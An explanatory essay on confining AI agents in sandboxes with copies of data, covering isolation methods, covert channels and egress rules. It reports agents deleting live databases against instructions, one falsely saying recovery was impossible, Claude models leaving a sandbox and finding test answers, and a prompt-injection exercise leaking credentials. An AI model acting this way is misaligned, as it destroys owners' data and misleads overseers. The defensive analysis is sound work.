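# Keeping AI in a sealed sandbox with a copy of the data: the argument and its critics

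## The proposal and the terms it uses

A common proposal for using AI safely is to run it in an isolated computing environment, give it a copy of the data instead of the real system, and limit its access to what the task requires. Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to clean up its patient records. Some patients appear twice under slightly different spellings, phone numbers are in the wrong column, and for years one doctor has typed allergies into the free-text notes instead of the allergy field. The clinic could connect the AI to the database its staff use all day. Or it could copy the database onto a machine with no connection to anything else, let the AI work there, and have someone review the corrected records before they go back. The second option seems obviously safer, and the proposal is to apply it as a general rule.

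Security engineers, government agencies and AI companies each recommend some version of this rule, and the versions differ more than one would expect from their shared vocabulary.

### Agents, live systems and copies

The AI in the clinic's case is an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code, editing files or calling other services. A plain chatbot only returns text for a person to read. An agent usually consists of a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) joined to tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies also say that agents work towards goals that the user has only partly specified. If the goal is to "tidy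 up the records", for example, the agent has to decide whether two women called Maria Lopez with the same birthday are one person. If it decides they are, and it has the right tools, it merges their records.

The most important distinction in *The Need for Agentic Data Environments* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab research laboratory, is between agents that only read data and agents that also write it. An agent that reads financial records to estimate revenue can give a wrong answer. If the same agent also files taxes, it overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents, so its errors have consequences before anyone reviews them. The laboratory cites an agent made by Cursor, a coding-tool company, that deleted the production database of a business called PocketOS with a single call, and an agent made by Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 although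 its instructions forbade it.

Engineers call the live system "production", where a change takes effect immediately for real people or equipment. If the agent wrongly merges the two Maria Lopezes in the clinic's live database at 10:15, the doctor who opens the file at 10:16 may read the wrong woman's allergies. A snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. The same wrong merge in a snapshot affects no patient until somebody copies it back to the live database. The snapshot also doesn't pick up later changes to the original, so a patient who registers that afternoon is missing from it.

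A copy can include more than data. Software teams often try out changes first in a staging environment, a test version of the whole live system. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, recommends that people who must give an agent credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system) choose ones for test or staging environments, "where any damage can be well contained". The most thorough version is *RAI Sandbox*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which an emulated environment duplicates all the hardware and software of the system around the AI component. CSIRO lists the extra cost of that duplication as a drawback.

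### What a sandbox is

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. In an early use of the idea in software security, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) sought to stop a faulty part of a program from corrupting other parts in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. The existing remedy gave each part its own memory space, but parts that communicated constantly then lost too much time switching between spaces. Wahbe and colleagues kept all the parts in one space, gave the untrusted part its own portion, and altered its code to keep it there.

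The name is a comparison to a child's sandbox. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* (Maass and colleagues, 2016) explains that a child's sandbox has clear edges, makes the children inside easier to watch and less likely to hurt anyone, and keeps the sand off the surrounding ground. The term's meaning has become less clear since 1993. Maass and colleagues gathered 101 candidate papers from leading security and systems conferences, of which 49 used the word and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some of those definitions described a separate place and others described a set of rules. Maass and colleagues combined the two, defining a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software.

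The term "encapsulation" was chosen over "isolation" because software in a sandbox often has to cooperate with something outside it to be useful. An ordinary sandbox therefore has openings in places someone has chosen. The proposal's sealed sandbox is stricter, with either no openings or only ones its owner controls.

Lawyers and regulators use the term "regulatory sandbox" for a legal trial in which a company tests a new product under an authority's supervision. The idea began with British rules for financial technology in 2016, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. The European Union's AI Act provides for such trials of AI systems, for a limited time and "where appropriate in real-world conditions". Spain opened one in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Other member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set theirs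 up, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. These trials do not in themselves involve technical isolation, so the clinic could take part in one with its agent connected directly to the live database, provided the authority had agreed to the plan. CSIRO mixes the two senses by including, among the known uses of its technical pattern, a Norwegian programme that gives companies free guidance on data protection.

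### The copy, the seal and the minimal access

People who recommend "a sandbox" for AI often mean three separate measures at once. One definition in NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, combines two of them by describing a highly controlled environment that also limits an application to "an essential set of computer permissions". The clinic could adopt any of the three without the others.

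The clinic could copy the database without sealing off the agent, and let it work on the copy from an ordinary office computer with an internet connection. The agent could not reach the live database, but it could send any patient's history anywhere. Or the clinic could cut the agent off from the internet and leave it connected to the live database. That would stop the agent from sending patient data outside, but not from merging the wrong patients' records.

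The remaining measure, which needs neither a copy nor a sandbox, is to give the agent an account on the live database that can read and edit only the phone number column. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access its task requires. The agent could still corrupt or disclose the phone numbers, but it could not read or change the allergy data. The restriction reduces what engineers call the blast radius, the most damage a failure could do given what the failing component can reach.

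Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How we contain Claude across products* why the blast radius has become a pressing concern for the company. Its engineers divide an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. They write that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as the agent gains abilities and access. A year earlier, they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, but such access was routine by the time they wrote.

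The best-known statement of the proposal compares the agent to a new employee. In *Sandboxing*, Addy Osmani asks the reader to imagine giving a new intern "full admin access to your production servers on day one". A sensible employer would offer a test environment instead, and Osmani wants the same for agents that write software. If the agent deletes a directory or installs something harmful, the damage happens in the sandbox and "your real codebase stays untouched". A person then reviews and verifies the result before merging it into the real code. Osmani, whose main worry is broken code, relies mainly on the copy and the review and says little about secrets.

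Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told IT Brew that a firm that gives an AI sensitive data and an internet connection will expect it to keep the data confidential, but "there is no way to ensure this". He said the firm must therefore "create the conditions that will prevent the AI" from leaking the data. He recommends that companies classify their data and divide their networks accordingly, so that the AI cannot reach the most sensitive data.

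Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) proposes a stricter version for OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines. Microsoft's security researchers advise against running it on an ordinary workstation at all. Anyone who must evaluate it should use a separate physical computer or a dedicated virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), with "dedicated, non-privileged credentials" and only non-sensitive data. The data condition would rule out the clinic's plan as it stands, because a snapshot of patient records is as sensitive as the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. These are two of the most cautious sources, and they recommend isolation and minimal access but do not endorse using a full copy of the real data, which is what makes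 the clinic's plan appealing.

### What can go wrong, and from where

Security specialists classify damage to a system by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that data stays secret from people who have no right to it. Integrity means that data stays correct and nobody changes it without authority. Availability means that data and systems stay usable when people need them. At the clinic, a patient list posted online is a loss of confidentiality, a penicillin allergy dropped from a record during a merge is a loss of integrity, and a database that will not open on Monday morning is a loss of availability. A system can lose one property and keep the others. For example, a thief who copies the records leaves every entry correct and the system running, and the clinic may not notice for months.

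Two of the three sources of such harm that Anthropic names are the user and the model. A user may intend harm or may be careless, like a receptionist who tells the agent to remove "inactive" patients without knowing what counts as inactive in the database. The model may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The engineers do not expect this problem to disappear as models improve, because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

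The third source is an outside attacker, who can target the agent's tools, files or network connection. Attackers can also use prompt injection, a method specific to language models, in which text the AI reads for its task contains instructions that it then follows. For example, the agent at the clinic might read a scanned referral letter that includes a sentence addressed to AI systems. A human clerk would ignore the sentence, but a language model may act on it because it receives both its instructions and its reading material as text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that monitors email and follows instructions in a message to download malicious software.

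Security researchers call a prompt injection indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent fetches or reads, and direct when they reach the agent through its own user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The colleague meant no harm, and Claude was doing what its user had apparently asked.

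It is often hard to predict which of these sources a harm will come from, and much of the proposal's appeal is that a limit on the environment does not require that prediction. Anthropic's engineers give the example of credentials. If credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or the model's own ingenuity.

### The argument in numbered form

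Written out in full, the proposal has five premises and a conclusion.

- **P1.** Work on a copy cannot damage the original.
- **P2.** A sealed sandbox lets neither data nor actions out.
- **P3.** Minimal access bounds the damage of any failure.
- **P4.** People can check what the sandbox passes out before anyone uses it.
- **P5.** Enough of the AI's usefulness survives these restrictions.
- **Conclusion.** People should run AI this way.

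P1 mainly protects the integrity and availability of the live records. Their confidentiality depends on P2, because the copy could also be stolen. P3 is a fallback. If the seal leaks or the agent misreads its task, P3 should limit the damage to what the agent could reach.

P2 and P4 contradict each other if taken literally, because there is nothing to check if nothing leaves the sandbox. The clinic also wants to get its corrected records out. The sensible reading is that everything leaving the sandbox must go through one exit that the clinic controls, where a person or a program inspects it. P2 is then about all the other exits, and P4 is about the quality of the inspection.

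The argument needs P5 because safety alone would not justify the conclusion. The clinic could be perfectly safe from the agent by not using one. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison says he gets "enormous value" from coding agents that run with as few restrictions as possible, but the risks worry him deeply. Osmani thinks a sandbox can make an agent more useful, because the agent can experiment freely while a person reviews only the final result instead of approving every command.

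The premises also differ in strength. P1 and P2 are absolute, so a single counterexample would refute either. The absolute wording is fair, since some people who work on the problem want this kind of assurance. DAPLab argues that safe automation needs guarantees rather than best efforts, because the possibility of a catastrophic loss deters organisations far more than its low probability warrants. P4 and P5 are matters of degree, and how far they hold depends on the task. A reviewer can compare forty merged patient records with the originals in an afternoon, but would need far longer for forty thousand.

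The conclusion is broader than most of the advice behind it. Osmani writes about coding agents, Microsoft writes about one product, and the six government agencies recommend isolation "where possible". A clinic that accepts all five premises for its record-cleaning job has a reason to do that job in a sandbox. It would need to reconsider the premises for an agent that books appointments, which has to act on the live calendar to be useful.

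## Working on a copy: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

P1 is the claim that work on a copy cannot damage the original. This is almost true by definition if the copy is truly separate, since changing a file on one disk doesn't change a file on another. The claim fails in practice when the copy and the original share something their owner has overlooked, such as a password. It also doesn't cover theft of the copy.

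### Kinds of copy

The simplest copy is a full snapshot. The database software writes out every record as it stood at, say, midnight, and the clinic loads the result onto the isolated machine, where the agent can read and change all of it.

A read-only replica is a second database that copies each change made to the live one, usually within moments, and accepts changes from nowhere else. Replit, for example, now lets its coding agent read live data through a replica, and warns that very recent changes "can take a moment to appear". The clinic's agent could use a replica to count the patients who have no allergy on file, but it could not correct a record.

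In a copy-on-write workspace, the agent reads the original files directly, but the software saves anything the agent writes in a separate layer. Only the changes take up new space, so the workspace is ready immediately, however large the data is. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe such a sandbox for agents on developers' own Linux machines. When the agent finishes, the user can merge the changes into the real files, discard them or keep them for inspection. Sandlock adds about five milliseconds to the start of a program, so a user could run every command in a fresh workspace. Discarding the layer undoes only changes to files, so it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

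A de-identified extract leaves out or replaces details that identify people, such as names, addresses and record numbers. Synthetic data goes further. A program learns statistical patterns from the real records, such as how often diabetes occurs with high blood pressure at a given age, and generates records of invented patients who fit those patterns.

Neither de-identified nor synthetic data would be enough for the clinic's clean-up. The work depends on names and phone numbers, which are among the first things de-identification removes. The clinic could use synthetic records to help test a clean-up procedure, but it would still have to run the procedure on the real ones. The job needs a snapshot or a copy-on-write workspace, and both give the agent the real data.

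### A worked example

Suppose the clinic has 100,000 patient records and its staff change 2% of them each day. The comparison below uses these invented numbers for an agent working on the live database and the same agent working on a snapshot.

| Event | Agent on the live database | Agent on a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes every record by mistake | The clinic loses 100,000 records until it restores a backup | The live database loses nothing |
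| Someone leaks everything the agent can read | 100,000 patients exposed | 100,000 patients exposed |
| One day passes | The agent sees current records | About 2,000 records are out of date |

With a recent backup, the clinic could also reverse the deletion in the live database, but it would lose anything staff had entered since the backup, and doctors would have no records to consult during the repair. The snapshot avoids both problems, so P1 holds for integrity and availability. It does nothing for confidentiality, and the clinic cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again.

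Copying can even make a leak more likely, since every copy is one more thing to steal. If the clinic keeps five copies and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Independence is a simplification, since five copies on one server, behind one administrator's password, would tend to leak together, and the combined chance would then be closer to 1%. The clinic can reduce the risk by deleting copies promptly. If the risk builds up evenly over the year and each copy exists for only a month, the 4.9% falls to about 0.4%.

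The snapshot also ages. After a week, about 13,200 of its records are out of date if changes fall on patients at random, or 14,000 if staff change different records every day. This hardly matters for finding duplicates, because most of last week's duplicates are still duplicates, but it matters a great deal for an agent that checks new prescriptions against allergies. The clinic could also damage the live database when it returns the corrections. If it replaced the whole database with a corrected snapshot one day old, it would erase the latest changes to about 2,000 records.

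The clinic knows how old its snapshot is, but people who use a stored collection of web pages often don't know how old the pages are. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains a setting that makes ChatGPT search saved pages instead of the live web. OpenAI does not promise to refresh any particular page by a particular time, some pages are missing, and the results may not show when a page was saved. The company advises against the setting for anyone who has to prove what a page contained at a given moment.

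### When the copy is not separate

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to the account on SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent ran its destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results.

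The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he wrote at the time in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He got his data back only because he checked the agent's statement himself.

Lemkin says the biggest cause was that a single database served both development and live use. He had never imagined that the preview and live versions of his app would share one, so he thought he was protected by a copy that didn't exist. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund, as NDTV reported. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent,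 according to Fortune (2025).

Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the live database. It works in a development database, and a user can try an update on a temporary, isolated copy of the live system before publishing it. Changes to the database's structure, such as a deleted column, still reach the live database when the user approves and publishes them.

Other organisations still let agents work directly on originals. Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. For such a job, P1 recommends using a copy of the footage on a separate machine.

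PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, did have a separate staging environment. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task there, as cautious advice would recommend. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found another token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave access to live data. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the guess fits the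 events.

The backups seemed to have gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest one that Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote of backups kept this way, "You have a copy in the same blast radius as the original." Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data, and that it also keeps off-site backups for disasters. Railway (2026) now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, as it already did for deletions on its dashboard, so that the owner can cancel them.

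The most serious weakness of P1, as the PocketOS case shows, is that a copy containing working credentials for the live system gives access to that system. A faithful copy of a company's systems will usually contain such credentials, because the software in it needs them to run. Replit's older database service had a related flaw. When a user duplicated an app, the duplicate kept the original's database connection, so both apps used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

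Engineers can search a copy for credentials, remove them before the agent starts, and limit what any remaining credential permits. This answers the objection if they find every credential. PocketOS had kept its token because nobody there knew how much it permitted.

An agent can also mistake the original for a copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), relays a Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent set that database as the disposable copy for a tool that empties its copy before use, and the tool reset all 22 tables. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. A separate test database would have helped only if the agent had no connection to the live one, because an agent with access to both could still have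 confused them.

### Taking the names out

The clinic could try to limit what a leak exposes by putting less in the copy. Removing names alone may not be enough, because other details can identify a person just as well.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed that a postal (ZIP) code, birth date and gender are often enough to identify someone in data without names. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address and those three details. Hospital data that many US states collected, and often passed on to researchers or companies, left out names but often included the same three details, so anyone with both datasets could use them to match records. Two genders, five postal codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters, so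 most voters' combinations were probably unique. From 1990 national census figures, Sweeney estimated that the three details were likely to single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%.

In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63%. Even at that rate, an extract of the clinic's database that included those three details would single out about 63,000 of its 100,000 patients.

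The "Safe Harbor" standard for de-identification in US health privacy law lists 18 categories of identifier to remove, including dates and geographic details. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, object that the standard suits tables with fixed columns and overlooks what correlations in a doctor's written notes can reveal. A rare diagnosis at a named clinic may be enough to identify a patient. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, write that news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses.

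Language models make such matching cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They turned each user's posts into a description without names or links and gave it to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), misidentified 25 and declined to answer for 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

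Lermen and colleagues warn that profiles linked to real names are much easier to identify than most, since their owners are not trying to hide. The researchers' other test, which is closer to the clinic's situation, used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists tested, although they could not fully verify the matches. These attacks need outside information. An agent in a sealed sandbox has no voter list or search engine to compare the records with, so the main danger is that an extract gets out.

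AI also improves the removal of identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tested this on 100 notes about children with cancer, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best-scoring language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96.0% of them, compared with 75.9% for TiDE, a purpose-built tool from Stanford. TiDE normally uses a list of each patient's known details, which it did not have in this test, so the gap may be smaller in a hospital. The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers, including local names and abbreviations that mean little outside the hospital.

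Even so, a rate of 96% left about two identifiers in the average note. Trying to remove more has risks, because tools also delete things that doctors need. A simple baseline tool in the same study often treated medications and diagnoses as identifiers. One doctor at the clinic typed allergies into the free-text notes, so a similar mistake there could delete the word "penicillin". Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues also caution in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* that papers on de-identification with language models often report near-perfect results, while questions remain about how reproducible and useful those results are. On this evidence, a leaked de-identified extract does less harm than a leaked snapshot, but the clinic still has to guard it.

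### Inventing the patients

Synthetic records avoid much of this, since an invented patient's record has no real person behind it. Their main weakness is rare cases. Suppose three of the clinic's 100,000 patients have a certain metabolic disease. A program can learn almost no general patterns from three records, so it may generate patients with that disease wrongly or not at all. If engineers tune the program until it reproduces the three records faithfully, its output begins to resemble the real patients, which brings back the privacy problem.

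Oddities in the data present the same difficulty. A generator might not reproduce one doctor's habit of putting allergies in the wrong field, and an agent that performed perfectly on the synthetic records could then miss those allergies in the real ones. Engineers can add the unusual cases they know about by hand. How much else is lost depends on the generator and the data. Synthetic records are therefore better for testing whether an agent can do a job at all than for showing that it will cope with every patient.

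### Instructions that survive copying

A copy preserves whatever text the original contained, including text that an attacker put there. The clinic's snapshot would include the referral letter with its sentence addressed to AI systems. OpenAI acknowledges that the saved pages in its offline search can still contain "malicious instructions". A stored copy of the web used to train models has the same weakness.

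Copying does remove some of the attacker's options. Editing a web page after OpenAI has saved it does not change the saved version, and the clinic can scan a snapshot for suspicious text before the agent reads it. But a scan will miss instructions that look like ordinary medical prose, and any snapshot taken after the letter arrived will contain the letter.

If the agent follows the instruction in the letter, it could remove a penicillin allergy from one patient's file in the snapshot, and the clinic might then copy that change into the live database along with thousands of legitimate corrections.

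## Sealing the sandbox: kinds of isolation and their limits

P2 is the claim that a sealed sandbox lets neither data nor actions out. Taken literally, it is false of almost every sandbox in use, because the program inside always shares something with the outside and usually needs a few openings to do its work. A looser version, that data can leave in useful amounts only through exits the owner controls, is still harder to achieve than it sounds.

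### Six kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the central part of an operating system. An ordinary program can't use the disk or the network directly and has to go through the kernel, using requests known as system calls. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of code, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a software engineer's guide. A flaw in that code may let a program escape its sandbox, so stronger kinds of isolation reduce the program's contact with the kernel the rest of the machine uses.

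| Kind of isolation | What it still shares with the outside | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and often many readable files | Very little speed |
| Container | The kernel | Little speed, some setup |
| Container with an intercepting layer | A small part of the kernel's services | Slower file access, and some programs fail |
| Virtual machine | The processor, the memory chips and the software that runs virtual machines | More memory and a slower start |
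| Separate computer | Any network it connects to | A machine to buy and maintain |
| Air gap | People, and whatever they carry in and out | Transfers and updates by hand, and no online model |

Process restrictions are rules that the kernel applies to a single program, such as letting it write only to one folder or blocking its network access. Sandlock, the copy-on-write sandbox, works this way. Wang and Zheng point out that setting up a container or a virtual machine can be excessive for a job that lasts fifty milliseconds. Several coding agents use similar rules. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* reports that Cursor's version interrupted users about 40% less than asking them to approve every command. The guide describes such rules as suitable for an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless", but less suitable against a determined attacker, who might find a flaw in the shared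 kernel.

A container gives a program its own set of files, its own list of running programs and its own network settings, so the program appears to have a machine to itself. But the program still sends its system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. In January 2024, a flaw in the standard software for running containers gave programs inside them access to the host machine's files.

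Sharing a kernel also puts availability at risk, because a kernel crash stops every container that uses it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and tests its agents. One agent ran an ordinary text search across the whole file system, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek still runs many of its tasks in containers because they start quickly and take up little room. One of its machines can hold up to 3,200 containers, but only 800 small virtual machines.

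An intercepting layer puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the real kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which handles most system calls itself and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the real kernel. An attacker would need a flaw in gVisor and then a way out through those calls. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) reports that, for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made reading files in sequence take roughly 20 to 40% longer. Neither delay mattered much, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. The slower reads would matter more in a job that mainly reads files, such as searching the clinic's scanned letters.

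A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. To escape, a program would usually need a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Both are much harder to attack than a full kernel. According to a comparison published by Docker, a company that makes container software, a full virtual machine needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and 30 to 60 seconds to start, while a very light container needs about 10 megabytes and less than a second. MicroVMs narrow the gap by leaving out most of the emulated hardware. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, puts the start-up time of Firecracker, a common microVM system, in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

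Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside one, and if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault.

A separate computer shares no processor or memory with the clinic's other systems, so a kernel or hypervisor flaw doesn't by itself expose them. But if the computer is on the clinic's network, the agent can still try to contact the server that holds the live database.

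An air gap keeps a machine disconnected from all others, as in the clinic's original plan. Someone then has to carry the snapshot in and the corrected records out, perhaps on a portable drive, which can carry other files too. The agent also can't use a model that runs on the model maker's servers, so the clinic would need a model it can download and a computer powerful enough to run it.

The isolation an AI needs depends on its job. In *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's overview, Kingscote (2026) suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, while tests of an AI's hacking abilities need layered defences. The clinic's agent has no reason to attack a kernel in its ordinary work, but its data is sensitive and a malicious referral letter could redirect it. A virtual machine with tight network rules would be a reasonable choice.

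### Lampson's confinement problem

A strong barrier around a program doesn't determine what the program can send through the remaining openings. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), a computer scientist then at Xerox, named this problem and imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The program could harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

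The confinement problem is how to let such a program use the data without letting it pass the data to anyone except its caller. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguish confinement from complete isolation, under which no information or control can flow between compartments. The clinic needs confinement because it has to give the agent records and get corrected ones back.

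Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He judged this "quite impractical", since even a harmless-looking request to the operating system is a call and can leak information. His revised rule allows calls to other programs if those programs are confined too, or if the customer trusts them not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. The clinic would have to trust at least the operating system, the sandbox software and every outside service that the agent uses.

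Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next. Otherwise it could store one customer's data and release it later. Deleting the sandbox after each job meets this requirement, but only if nothing in it survives. Anthropic points out that agents increasingly keep notes and other files between sessions. If the clinic's agent kept notes on patients and later did another job with an internet connection, the earlier isolation would have done little to protect their data.

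Confinement also requires complete mediation, which means that every relevant action has to pass a checkpoint. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenClaw and three similar agent programs met this standard. They tried 16 attacks on the programs, mostly with the recommended settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

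Five of the attacks tested the programs' sandboxing. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none of them. Nanobot blocked all five, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing works when developers implement it correctly, but that small mistakes let the remaining attacks through.

The network tests show that partial mediation, such as restricting web traffic but not messaging, still leaves an attacker a way out. Of the four programs, only NemoClaw stopped its agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but an attacker could still make all four send unauthorised messages.

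Ghosh tries to achieve complete mediation by removing the virtual machine's network card. Commands from the host, outgoing connections and finished work must pass through a few openings on the host computer, where a program that the agent cannot reach approves and records them. The record doesn't cover what the agent does inside the virtual machine without using an opening.

### Covert channels and their capacity

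Information can leak through covert channels, which are parts of a system that weren't meant for communication and that an owner may not think to guard. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system. Completely blocking the known ones can also take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry.

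The US Defense Department later quantified this idea. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its computer security criteria known as the Orange Book, calls a capacity above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It calls less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most uses. The threat from a channel depends on what data there is to steal, as a calculation with the clinic's 100,000 patients shows.

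| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| One yes-or-no fact about every patient | 100,000 bits | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| A 10-gigabyte database | 80 billion bits | About 2,500 years | About 25 years |

A limit of one bit per second would therefore protect the database as a whole, but not a key or a list of which patients have HIV. The clinic could reduce the risk further by keeping keys out of the sandbox and shutting it down after each job. But in an hour the channel could still carry 3,600 bits, or about 450 characters of plain text, which is enough for the names and diagnoses of several patients.

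*A Guideline on Covert Channels* explains that reducing a covert channel's capacity often slows the system for its legitimate users. It therefore recommends that, where possible, a system should be able to log the use of any channel that may carry more than one bit every ten seconds. Even at that rate, a channel could leak a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes.

A covert channel also needs a receiver outside the sandbox. That makes covert channels a serious concern for a military system that a spy may have tampered with, and a smaller one for a clinic using a commercial agent. The clinic's data is much more likely to leave through an opening that somebody made on purpose.

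### Why working sandboxes have openings

Ghosh says a coding agent needs three things from outside the sandbox: a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back its work. Each can also leak data or do damage.

The hardest opening to avoid is the connection to the model. An agent's tools may run in the clinic's sandbox while the model runs on its maker's servers. The agent then has to send those servers any text the model has to process, including patient records. Confidential data therefore leaves the sandbox during normal operation, and the clinic relies on the model's maker to protect it.

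Coding agents also need software packages, ready-made code that other programs depend on. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocks general internet access for the code it runs but lets that code get packages through OpenAI's internal servers. DeepSeek decides such access task by task, so an agent may have access to one package collection but not another. A sandbox that runs for months will also need security updates, and its owner will want a way to monitor it from outside.

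Owners manage these openings through egress control, rules about which outside destinations a sandboxed program may contact. Usually they list the approved destinations in an allowlist and block everything else. At the company Maiti describes, research and development agents may contact Anthropic, the code-hosting site GitHub and a project-management service, while operations agents may contact Anthropic and two messaging services. The lists need upkeep because services change their network addresses and developers sometimes need temporary exceptions. In Ghosh's system, a connection to an unlisted destination can wait up to two minutes for a person on the host computer to approve it.

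An allowlist controls who receives data but not what data they receive. Ghosh accepts this limit and warns that some approved services can pass data on to others. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, adds that companies built most allowlists to stop data from leaving, but each entry also extends what a program in the sandbox can reach. A flaw in an approved service can give the program a way out, as happened in one of the 2026 escapes.

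### Anthropic's approved destination

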